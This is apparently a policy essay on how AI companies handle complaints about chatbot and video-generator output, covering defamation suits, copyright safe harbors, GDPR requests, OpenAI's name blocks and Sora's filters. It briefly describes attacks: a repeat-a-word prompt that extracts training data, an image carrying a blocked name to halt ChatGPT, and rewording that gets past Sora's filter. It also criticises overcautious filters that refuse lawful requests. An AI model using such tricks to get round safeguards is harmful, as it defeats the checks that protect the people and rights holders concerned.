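An early ruling supports Goldberg. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that this was false and didn't publish it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reader in the journalist's position couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he knew. It also found no negligence, actual malice or harm to Walters. But Walters hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, so the case didn't test what happens when a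 company ignores a complaint.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. The company says the summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers canceled contracts as a result.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says in his complaint that he sent Google cease-and-desist letters for about two years over false claims by its AI, including accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that he hadn't identified anyone who saw or believed the claims, and hadn't shown actual malice. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge called such cases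 "a new frontier for defamation law" but said that ordinary precedents governed this early stage. She didn't decide whether Starbuck's allegations were true.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise the company on AI bias. The settlement let him influence much more than the chatbot's false statements about him. A removal system that confined each complaint to a specific output would limit this kind of bargaining.

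James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois is a closer test of Volokh's argument. Keene, whose work as an informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. In September 2026 a judge let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint lists further false answers from June 2026 onward, long after he says he told Google about the problem. Google may have a defense if the new answers came from different searches or used different words. The court may have to decide how wide a range of outputs one notice covers.

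The error may come from confusing Keene with Larry Hall, the prisoner he informed on, who is serving a life sentence. If so, a filter that blocked "life sentence" near Keene's name would also block accurate accounts of how the two men met. A useful filter would have to distinguish claims about Keene's sentence from claims about Hall's.

German courts have gone further than American ones. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a Munich court had ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). A host can usually say that it didn't know what a user had posted, but that excuse is weaker when the speech is the company's own, so answering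 complaints promptly may not be enough to protect it.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, proposes much narrower liability in *AI free speech and fitting LLMs into existing law* (2025). It would treat an AI company as the author of a false claim under section 230 only if the complainant shows real harm, the company failed to act within a reasonable time after adequate notice, and the user did not steer the chatbot toward the accusation. The notice would have to give the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false.

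Requiring a notice to include the exact prompt would deter vague complaints and let the company try to reproduce the answer. But someone who learns about a false answer from an employer or a neighbor may not know the prompt. The rule should also accept other evidence, such as a screenshot of the answer. Otherwise, a company could ignore a notice about a damaging answer because a detail was missing. If the company had to block only that exact prompt, the complainant would need to send a new notice for every rewording.

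### Rebuilding section 512 for copyright

Copyright already has a notice system, but it probably doesn't cover what a model generates. Section 512(c) protects a host that stores material "at the direction of a user". *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which the retailer Williams-Sonoma sued Amazon over copyrighted material that Amazon's algorithms had selected. The judge wasn't convinced at an early stage that the safe harbor applied. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, but a developer that trains a model and generates its output resembles a host storing a user's file even less than Amazon did. A website where users upload their own models would have a better argument for protection.

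Henderson and colleagues expect that, if the safe harbor did apply, a "takedown" would usually mean filtering the model's output, because there is no stored answer to delete and retraining is expensive. They also advise developers to filter before anyone complains, because responding to a notice may not protect them.

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) agree that section 512 rarely fits AI models but think judges could recreate it. Courts have had more than two decades to decide how a responsible online service behaves, and they may expect the same from AI companies. Lee and colleagues describe three ways courts could do this. They could hold users responsible for infringing output and make the company liable only once it knows about specific infringements. They could let a company rely on fair use only if it takes reasonable precautions, including acting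 on what it learns. Or they could find a company liable but order it to stop only the infringements it knows about.

*Cox v. Sony* has since made the route based on users' infringement much harder, because knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability. The other two routes remain possible, particularly if courts hold that the developer itself makes the infringing copy.

A court-made system would probably work differently from section 512. Lee and colleagues expect copyright owners to identify their works and demand that a company block anything substantially similar. Some might submit whole catalogs, as they do with YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a database of protected works. The company would then run a permanent filter for works its model might never reproduce.

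Filtering would also be harder than it is for YouTube, because future outputs may resemble a work in many different ways. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that checks each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, against public code. Lee and colleagues note that a 149-character match wouldn't trigger the filter but could still raise a copyright problem. Loosening the match requirement would catch more copying but also block more short, standard phrases of code.

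The developer of an open-weight model can't run a filter on other people's computers. Lee and colleagues think a sympathetic court could allow developers to distribute such models because the models have many lawful uses, while a less sympathetic court could say that the developer chose to build a model it can't correct. If courts took the less sympathetic view, developers might keep models trained on unlicensed works inside closed services and release open models only if they were trained on public-domain or licensed material, or with methods that memorize very little. That would favor companies that can afford to run a filtered service or buy licenses.

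### Whether a model contains a copy

The legal position of open-weight models also depends on whether their weights count as a copy of the training data. Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom, and argued that bringing the model into the country was unlawful. The judge disagreed because the weights do not store or reproduce the photographs.

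A week later a Munich court ruled the other way on song lyrics. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA showed that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce lyrics from nine well-known songs. The court held that the model contained the lyrics in a form that copyright law treats as a reproduction, even though its weights are only numbers. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output.

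The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The courts applied different laws, and GEMA had shown that the model reproduced particular works nearly word for word, while Getty's claim didn't depend on the model storing its pictures. A court could consistently hold that a model contains the few works it has memorized but not the millions that only influenced its weights.

In a removal system that followed the London court's view, a complaint would concern what the model produces, and a good filter could resolve it. On the Munich court's view, a memorized song remains in the weights even if a filter always blocks it, so the owner could ask the developer to change the model. On that view, a site that offers the model for download might also be distributing a copy of the song. The owner would still need to show that the model had memorized the particular work, and most owners probably couldn't.

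### Different duties for different companies

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, would write a new safe harbor instead of waiting for courts to extend the old one. A company would earn immunity by performing the duties that match its role:

| Role | Duties |
|---|---|
| Data supplier | Disclose where the data came from |
| Model developer | Curate the training data, reduce memorization and watermark output |
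| Deployer, which offers the model to users | Filter output, handle complaints and have a policy on repeat infringers |

A new AI Division in the Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards developed with the industry.

Complaints would therefore go to the company that runs the filter, which can usually act fastest. A developer that releases its weights could meet its own duties without controlling everyone who downloads them. This would leave it much better off than it would be before the unsympathetic court that Lee and colleagues describe. Certification could also spare a small company a long lawsuit to prove its compliance, like the one the video site Veoh went through.

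Companies would have to do much more work before anyone complains. Unlike a host under section 512, a deployer in the AI harbour would have to filter constantly. A startup that collected data, trained a model and ran a chatbot would have all three sets of duties. The proposal would probably need an exemption for small firms like the Digital Services Act's, at least for the audits and the most expensive filters. The filter would also need to allow quotation and parody, because a company whose immunity depends on blocking copies has little reason to defend those uses.

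### The case against a compulsory system

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, thinks lawmakers shouldn't force chatbot companies to answer notices. People can compare a chatbot's answer with other chatbots' answers, news sites and search results, and Zhang argues that this competition can correct many false or harmful answers without regulation. Zhang accepts that carefully designed rules may be necessary for copyright and privacy, where competition works less well.

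Zhang argues that a compulsory notice-and-takedown system for chatbots would be dangerous because chatbots don't meet three conditions that make the system work for copyright. Infringing files circulate in public, so removing one can stop it from spreading, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private. Copyright notices rest on fairly concrete evidence, but people disagree about what makes an answer biased or misleading. Hosts can also remove files cheaply, while a chatbot company might have to revise its training data and retrain its model, and the new answers might still displease many people.

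The argument about privacy is weak for defamation. Zhang says that a false answer may do no harm if the user is critical enough, but the person it harms is often someone else. For example, a busy employer might reject an applicant without checking an accusation, and the applicant couldn't correct the answer because she wouldn't know about it. AI Overviews are also less private than a chatbot conversation, since Google can show similar summaries to everyone who searches for the same name.

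Zhang is right that many complaints would be subjective, but copyright complaints are less clear than Zhang assumes. Urban and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the requests they checked were of questionable validity. A system could reduce the problem by covering only verifiable claims, such as whether someone has a criminal conviction, and not complaints that an answer is unfair. That would exclude many of the disputes Zhang worries about, but also some real victims who can't prove their case.

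Zhang and Volokh disagree about cost because they expect companies to do different work. Zhang imagines researchers revising datasets and retraining models, while Volokh imagines an employee adding a line to a filter's table. Volokh's version seems much more realistic for a single false accusation, but a filter would be useless for a complaint that a model is politically biased, so Zhang's concern is justified there. A compulsory system should therefore require companies to take reasonable steps against a specific output, not to change the model's general tendencies.

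Zhang does not object to voluntary complaint channels, which most large chatbot companies already offer, because competition gives companies a reason to improve their answers. But a person falsely named as a murderer in a chatbot's answer may not be a customer. If the false answer doesn't bother users, the company loses little by not correcting it.

### Complaints without a duty to remove

The European Union has tried a middle course with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the copyright chapter agree to name a contact for copyright owners and accept electronic complaints. They must handle complaints diligently, without arbitrary decisions and within a reasonable time. They can decline a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one they have already answered from the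 same owner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

The complaints concern a company's failure to keep its promises under the chapter. One promise is to use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, so a songwriter could complain that a model keeps producing her lyrics. The company would have to deal with her complaint but not necessarily block the song. Because a complaint doesn't automatically put the company at risk of liability, the company has less reason than a host under the DMCA to grant weak requests. It may also reject valid ones, and the songwriter would then still have to go to court.

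The right to decline repeated complaints addresses a problem that the DMCA left to hosts. Someone like Ella Miller couldn't make a company keep reconsidering the same request. But she could change a few words or name another photograph, and the company would then have to decide whether the new complaint was manifestly unfounded. The code would work better if companies could also limit complaints from senders with a long record of bad ones, as platforms can under the Digital Services Act.

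Some harmful outputs have no obvious victim to complain. If a chatbot gives useful instructions for making a weapon, the danger is to the public, and the person who discovers the problem is often a researcher. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting such flaws, modeled on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard form to describe the flaw, the system affected and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. A coordinating center would pass reports to other companies, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

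Here the safe harbor protects the person who reports the problem. A copyright owner can usually visit a web page without breaking its rules, but a researcher may have to violate a chatbot's terms of service to show that it will explain how to build a bomb, and some researchers would not report what they find without legal protection.

A report of this kind also leads to an investigation before anyone decides what to remove. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Blocking requests to repeat a word stops that trick but leaves the memorized passages in the model, where another prompt might reach them. A company that treated the report as a takedown notice could block the prompt and do nothing more.

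A rival could still exaggerate a flaw, or a cautious company could respond to a report about one dangerous answer by refusing every question about viruses. A standard form helps with exaggeration because other people can try to reproduce the result. To limit excessive refusals, the developer should also test the fix on legitimate questions, such as a medical student's question about how a virus spreads.

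## Requests AI companies already receive: named people and protected characters

People began asking AI companies to suppress particular outputs before any law specified how the companies should respond. One of the first was Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, Australia, who learned from members of the public that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (April 2023) reported that he might sue OpenAI if it didn't correct the claim that he had gone to prison.

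### How one complaint led to a block

Hood had exposed the bribery, which he discovered in 2005 as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. The case ended in guilty pleas and heavy fines. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that ChatGPT got many of the names, dates and places right. But its answer also included the false claim that he had spent 30 months in jail. Anyone who checked a few of the accurate details would have had more reason to believe that claim.

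Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the letter that comes before a defamation suit in Australia. Hood says it was difficult even to work out whom to write to. Section 512 avoids this problem by making hosts register an agent for complaints. OpenAI ignored the letter at first, then pointed to a small disclaimer on its website after several reminders. Hood was also telling his story to the press. The company eventually corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message when someone asked about his past.

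Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Hood told the newspaper that he dropped the case because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and because the changes had reduced the damages he could expect to win. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a quiet settlement in which, according to Hood's lawyer, OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Both accounts could be true if Hood gave up his claim in return for the removal.

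In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the app displayed an error and closed the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, anywhere in the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users reported the same for David Faber, Guido Scorza and Brian Hood. The chat closed even when a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests that the filter was checking the model's output.

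The filter was in the ChatGPT apps, not in the model. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, points out that it didn't affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. If the model still had Hood's story wrong, a recruiter's software using the API could have repeated the accusation. The filter was also too broad, because it stopped ChatGPT users from even asking who had exposed the bribery.

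### Why these six names?

OpenAI explained only one of the blocks, telling the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Most of what people have said about the other names is guesswork, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* collects much of it.

| Name | Documented | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI made the older ChatGPT return an error about him | The later block was the same fix |
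| Jonathan Turley | He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. He says he never sued and OpenAI never contacted him | OpenAI reacted to the publicity |
| Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert | He posted about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | OpenAI met his request by blocking his name |
| Jonathan Zittrain | He hasn't threatened to sue or asked for a block | His writing about AI agents prompted it |
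| David Faber | Nothing | He made a privacy request |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake | It concerned a theater historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with someone else, or an heir to the Rothschild fortune |

Benj Edwards, who covered the story for Ars Technica, disagrees that the reasons are unknown. In a comment under the Techdirt article, he says the filter dates from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI hasn't disputed his reporting. The date looks wrong for the settlement, which Panichi reported in February 2024. But a Techdirt reader noticed that Hood's name broke ChatGPT about a month after he threatened to sue, so the filter may well have started with him, though that doesn't explain why it includes the names of people who never complained.

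OpenAI also didn't block the name of everyone who took legal action. When Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, the Georgia radio host who was suing OpenAI at the time, ChatGPT answered normally, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Turley's name was blocked even though he hadn't sued. Outsiders couldn't tell from these results what rule OpenAI used, if it had one.

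According to Techdirt, OpenAI blocks names because that is the cheapest way to end a legal threat. This fits the host's formula, since defending even a weak defamation suit costs more than ChatGPT's answers about one law professor are worth to OpenAI.

Blocking names also caused problems for other people. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Kowatek, gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list. If one of the students is called David Mayer, ChatGPT refuses the whole task. Hundreds of people may share that name, and each would have had trouble using ChatGPT for anything that mentioned it, such as a job application.

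The block also gave strangers a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of a math equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could have used a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

People who wanted to ask ChatGPT about Turley's work were blocked too. He often comments on constitutional law and argued before Congress against impeaching Donald Trump. A student who asked ChatGPT to summarize that argument would have got an error message, although nobody had complained about the argument. OpenAI soon restored "David Mayer", but Entrepreneur reported that the other five names still ended conversations.

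### OpenAI's form for personal data

According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they think it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They don't need an account, and an authorized representative can make the request on their behalf. The right comes from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

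The requester fills in an online form with the personal details at issue, links to ChatGPT conversations that contain them, precise reasons for removal, a contact address and proof of identity. The identity check makes it much harder to complain under an invented name, as someone did against Press Gazette, but it also requires people with privacy complaints to give OpenAI a copy of a government ID, such as a passport.

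OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against free expression and the public interest, much as Google does when it delists a page from searches for a name. It considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, the harm it may cause, and whether it comes from an official source. It gives more protection to information about someone's childhood. No single factor is decisive, and OpenAI may refuse the request.

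Hood would probably succeed under these rules. He has a public role as a mayor, but court records could show that he was the whistleblower, and OpenAI says that clearly incorrect information counts in favor of removal.

A harder case would be a surgeon who wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning that a medical board disciplined her fifteen years ago. The age of the finding helps her, but OpenAI also considers whether information helps people assess a professional, so her current patients have an interest in keeping it available. The surgeon can explain at length why the finding no longer matters. Her patients don't know that she has asked, so nobody is likely to appeal if OpenAI grants the request.

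OpenAI says it judges accuracy from the evidence the requester supplies and can't investigate disputed facts itself. Like the European test for delisting, this approach works better for claims that come from a published source than for claims the model invented.

According to the page, a successful request keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers but doesn't change search engines or other websites. The page doesn't describe how OpenAI does this. A filter for one false claim would leave everything else about the person available, while a filter on the name would repeat the problem of 2024. On the form, OpenAI asks for the specific data involved, which suggests something narrower than a name block.

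OpenAI's page also gives no figures on how many people make requests or how many succeed. If OpenAI published how many requests it refuses, as Google does for delisting, readers could tell whether it really weighs the public interest or just grants most requests.

### Complaints to European regulators

People can complain to a data protection authority if OpenAI refuses their request. Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him this was impossible, and noyb filed a complaint under the GDPR, which entitles people to have incorrect data about them corrected. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI's position was that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the date.

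A wrong birthday shows the limits of blocking more clearly than a serious accusation does. If OpenAI filtered out one wrong date for Schrems's birthday, the model could give another. OpenAI could block all answers about his birthday, but that would stop the error without correcting it. To give the right date, ChatGPT would have to look it up, for example by searching the web.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time with Norway's regulator, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen (noyb, 2025). BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT falsely told him he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. According to a news report on Youboox, noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model to eliminate inaccurate results,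 and to fine the company.

By then ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. According to heise online, noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. If so, a general product improvement helped Holmen more than a filter would have, because it also let ChatGPT give accurate answers about him. But the model might still produce the story when it isn't using search, which is why noyb wanted OpenAI to change the model itself.

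Outsiders couldn't confirm how the false answer arose. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots, and none produced the story. It noted that without the full conversation, nobody could rule out that Holmen's earlier messages had influenced the answer. Noyb replied that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that other accounts had produced the same story, but it didn't publish evidence. Companies update their chatbots often, so failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that the complainant made it up. Complainants should therefore save the whole conversation, and companies should test a complaint on the version of the model that the complainant used.

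Regulators have been slow to decide complaints about chatbots. When noyb filed the Holmen complaint, TechCrunch (2025) noted that Poland's data protection authority had been investigating another complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 without reaching a decision. That was 18 months, longer than many versions of a chatbot last. The subject of a damaging false answer therefore needs the company to get the decision right the first time.

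### One senator and a whole model

Some people can take a request directly to a company's leadership instead of filling out a form. On October 30, 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of open-weight models. When someone asked Gemma whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, it made up an accusation and supplied links to news articles that didn't exist. It also got the year of her first state senate campaign wrong by 11 years. Blackburn (2025) asked Google to remove the defamatory material and prevent similar output, and ended with a broader demand: "Shut it down until you can control it."

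The next evening Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. The announcement was vague about the reason. Ars Technica, in a report carried in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, inferred a link to Blackburn because she had published her letter only hours earlier. By Blackburn's account, Google later replied to her that the withdrawal was enough to mitigate the risk, which supports the inference.

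Google responded to a false claim about one person by removing Gemma from AI Studio, which ended every use of the model there, including writing code and translating letters. Google lost little, since it still had its flagship Gemini models and left Gemma available to developers elsewhere. People who relied on AI Studio because they lacked the hardware or skill to run Gemma themselves probably lost the most.

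The withdrawal didn't satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn either. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), her office objected that developers had already copied Gemma's weights into hundreds of other applications. She was right that those copies could still produce the false accusation.

Blackburn also argued that Google could have prevented the problem, because Gemini didn't invent an accusation when she asked it the same question. Gemini's better answer doesn't show that Google could make Gemma equally reliable. Gemini is a much larger model that can search the web, and Google can filter its answers, which it can't do for downloaded copies of Gemma.

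Blackburn saw the false answers as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Her examples concern only herself and the activist Robby Starbuck, too few to tell whether she is right. A fair test would ask Gemma the same leading question about many politicians from both parties and count the invented accusations. If Gemma invented crimes for everyone, the right remedy would be to make it more likely to answer "I don't know", because blocking answers about Blackburn would leave everyone else exposed.

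Gemma later returned to AI Studio. Google's April 2026 announcement of the next generation, *Gemma 4*, lists the site among the places to try the new models. It says that developers have downloaded Gemma more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. It doesn't mention false claims about people, so the public can't tell whether Google fixed the problem or waited until attention had moved on.

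### Sora's opt-out for characters

Copyright owners have more influence over AI companies than most individuals do, but OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 launched with more protection for real people than for fictional characters. OpenAI released it on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that users would control their own likenesses and that Sora would block most depictions of public figures. Users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out, according to Jackson's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (2025).

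Unlike a DMCA notice, an opt-out from OpenAI's Sora was supposed to stop all future videos of a character. But Barkin (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that studios couldn't opt out everything they owned at once and had to submit separate requests for specific characters or flag particular videos. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, and opting out just those characters would have taken a separate request for each.

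Barkin adds that OpenAI told big studios and talent agencies about the policy, but smaller creators might not have heard of it. An illustrator could therefore find their one popular character in thousands of videos before learning that there was an opt-out form. The opt-out seems to have worked for Disney, which knew about it and had lawyers to use it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, Disney opted out and users soon found that they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader.

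Many other characters remained available, and users put them in videos that the characters' owners would not have approved, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. Hollywood agencies also accused OpenAI of misleading them. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* cites a Hollywood Reporter investigation that found the company had told some owners they would have to opt out and others that they wouldn't.

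Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of the revenue from videos that used them. In the same post, *Sora update #1*, he warned that some videos would still get through. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, wasn't satisfied. Its head, Charles Rivkin, said preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners', according to TheWrap's *MPA Calls on OpenAI to Take ‘Immediate and Decisive Action’*.

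Copyright owners make a similar complaint about section 512, but the case for making the company do the work is stronger with Sora, because OpenAI trained the model and generated the videos itself.

### When Sora refused Dracula

Within eight days of the launch, Sora's new filters were blocking requests for characters in the public domain, including Winnie-the-Pooh and Steamboat Willie (the earliest version of Mickey Mouse). 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes how a reporter asked for Dracula (from Bram Stoker's 1897 novel) hanging out in Paris and got a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

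These mistakes are understandable because a filter that checks only the name can't distinguish the Pooh of the 1926 book, which anyone may use, from Disney's later version, which is still protected. Requiring permission makes the problem worse. Dracula has no owner to grant it, so Sora could allow him only if OpenAI kept a separate list of characters that are free to use.

One user complained that Sora was flagging 90% of their requests, and almost 300 people replied to a discussion of the change on Reddit. Neither number measures how often Sora refused lawful requests. Some of these people were surely annoyed because they could no longer make videos of Pikachu, which the studios wanted Sora to refuse. OpenAI could have measured the error rate by checking a random sample of refused prompts, as Urban and colleagues did with takedown notices.

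OpenAI conceded that "overmoderation is super frustrating" but said it was important to be conservative while people were still adjusting to the technology, according to Fortune (2025). Like a host that receives takedown notices, OpenAI had a reason to block too much, since a studio could sue, while a wrongly refused user could only cancel a subscription.

Sora's filter was strict but unreliable. It refused to generate a Victorian vampire, yet a reporter at 404 Media got an accurate imitation of a blocked Nintendo game by rewording the request. This worked because OpenAI had blocked requests for the game without removing it from what the model had learned. Nintendo could have sued over some of the material Sora still produced.

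A filter also can't reliably identify parody, which US law often protects. Some of the most popular videos after the change were jokes about the filter, many featuring Lego figures. Sora's filter had to classify each joke from a prompt of perhaps a dozen words.

### Control over the dead

Sora's rule against depicting public figures didn't stop users from making videos of public figures who had died. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop sending them to her. On October 17, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had paused depictions of King at the request of his estate, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports.

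*OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the videos that led to the pause were called "disrespectful." OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likenesses. Other estates could also ask the company to stop such depictions.

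The pause covered all depictions of King. It stopped the racist videos, which is hard to object to, but it would also have stopped a teacher from making a short scene of him at the 1963 March on Washington. If the request had come through OpenAI's form for personal data, the company would have had to weigh the public interest, but for historical figures it announced in advance that the family's wishes would prevail. A dictator's grandchildren could presumably use the same policy to stop unflattering videos about him, unless OpenAI made an exception.

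OpenAI could have adopted a narrower rule that blocked racist and sexual depictions of any historical figure and allowed other depictions. This would also have protected figures with no estate to write to OpenAI on their behalf. The rule would have been harder to enforce, because the filter would have to classify what a video shows rather than recognize a face. The filter would still have made mistakes, but fewer would have affected history lessons.

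Well-organized groups got results from OpenAI within days, while other people waited longer. In November, Fortune reported a flood of Sora videos of women being strangled. It also reported a critic's warning that women were being harassed with fetish content that got past the app's ban on nudity. An invented woman in such a video has no estate or studio to complain for her, so OpenAI would have had to act without a request.

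Talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA announced in October that they and OpenAI supported the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas of people, according to MPR News (2025).

### What happened to Sora in 2026

Disney first opted out of Sora, then agreed to license its characters for Sora videos and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The power to block a character had become something Disney could sell, as music companies sell permission to YouTubers through Content ID. Fans would have benefited, since they could have made videos that the filter had refused. But the agreement would not have helped someone making a lawful parody that Disney disliked.

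In March 2026 OpenAI said it would shut Sora down, and the app closed on April 26. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the Disney deal also ended, before any money changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the deal involved stock warrants instead of a cash license fee.

Copyright complaints don't seem to have been the main reason Sora closed. Axios says that Sora used a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for other products. Downloads had also fallen by 45% by January. Some users may have left because of the filters, but many new apps lose users once the novelty wears off. Sora lasted less than seven months, which left little time to find out whether OpenAI could have reduced the mistaken refusals, or whether owners other than Disney would have allowed their characters back.

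## Likeness laws and the sites that host downloadable models

OpenAI could decide how to respond when Disney or Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained about Sora, but US websites have less choice when someone complains about a sexual image of themselves. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, in most circumstances, to publish such an image without the person's consent, even if an AI model generated it. It also requires sites that carry users' material to remove the image on request. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the Senate, would create a similar procedure for realistic imitations of anyone's face or voice, and for some of the AI models that produce them.

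### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

If a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself on a forum, Section 512 probably won't help her, because she doesn't own the copyright in a picture that a stranger generated. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, she can send the forum a signed request that says where the picture is, how to contact her, and that she believes in good faith that she didn't consent to it. She doesn't have to swear to anything. The forum must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies", but a cropped version isn't identical, so she would have to send another request for that.

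The Act doesn't let the person who posted the picture file a counter-notice, and it doesn't require the forum to tell them about the removal. It also has no penalty for false requests. If the forum removes a picture in good faith because the publication looks unlawful, it isn't liable for the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

The removal duty is also broader than the crime. The crime excludes pictures of adults that are a matter of public concern or that show what the person voluntarily exposed in public. The removal section has no such exceptions, so a naked protester who later regretted the protest could ask a social network to remove a photojournalist's picture of it, and the network would have two days to decide.

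A platform that fails to comply can owe the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, up to $53,088 per violation. If a file is worth $5 to the host, removing it is cheaper than keeping it when the chance of that penalty is above about 1 in 10,600. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to review requests in good faith but "err on the side of removing" suspected deepfakes unless they are clearly lawful.

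That advice is easier to defend here than it would be for copyright, because a victim's picture keeps spreading if a site wrongly refuses a request, while a wrong removal usually takes down only a single post. But some people earn their living from sexual images of themselves. An adult performer's former partner could pose as her and ask a site to delete her videos, and the Act doesn't require proof of identity. Letting her object after the removal would protect her without making real victims wait.

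### The first months of enforcement

Congress gave platforms a year, until May 2026, to set up a removal process. The FTC (2026) then began enforcing the law and opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignored a valid request or have no process for making one. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asking people to use the site if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours.

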